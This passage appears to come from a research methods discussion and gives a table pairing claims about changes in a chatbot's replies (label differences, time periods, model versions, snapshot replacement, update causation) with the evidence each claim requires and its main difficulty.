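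### Which claims need which evidence

The table starts with the claim that needs the least evidence. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* has good support for the first two claims and partial support for the third. Kirgis and colleagues come close to supporting the fifth, though they used the API.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Replies labelled X differed from replies labelled Y | A label on each reply, the same scoring for both groups, and enough replies to make chance unlikely | Missing labels, and scores that depend on length |
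| People got worse replies in the later period | Reliable dates and similar people in both periods | New users and deleted chats |
| Users and topics don't explain the difference | The same people under both labels, with similar requests and conversations of similar length | People's requests change over time |
| Model X behaves differently from model Y | Evidence that the slug records the model that replied, plus the same messages sent to both models or use of both in the same weeks | Routing by content, and several versions under each label |
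| The service changed while the label stayed the same | Fixed messages repeated in the same settings, or a clear break in many people's replies | Somebody has to save replies before the change |
| A new snapshot replaced the old one | The provider's statement or logs, or evidence against a change in prompt, memory, routing and serving software | Outsiders can rarely check all of these |
| This update caused the change | The dates of the rollout, a break at those dates, and a similar group that didn't get the update | Other changes on the same days, and too few replies |
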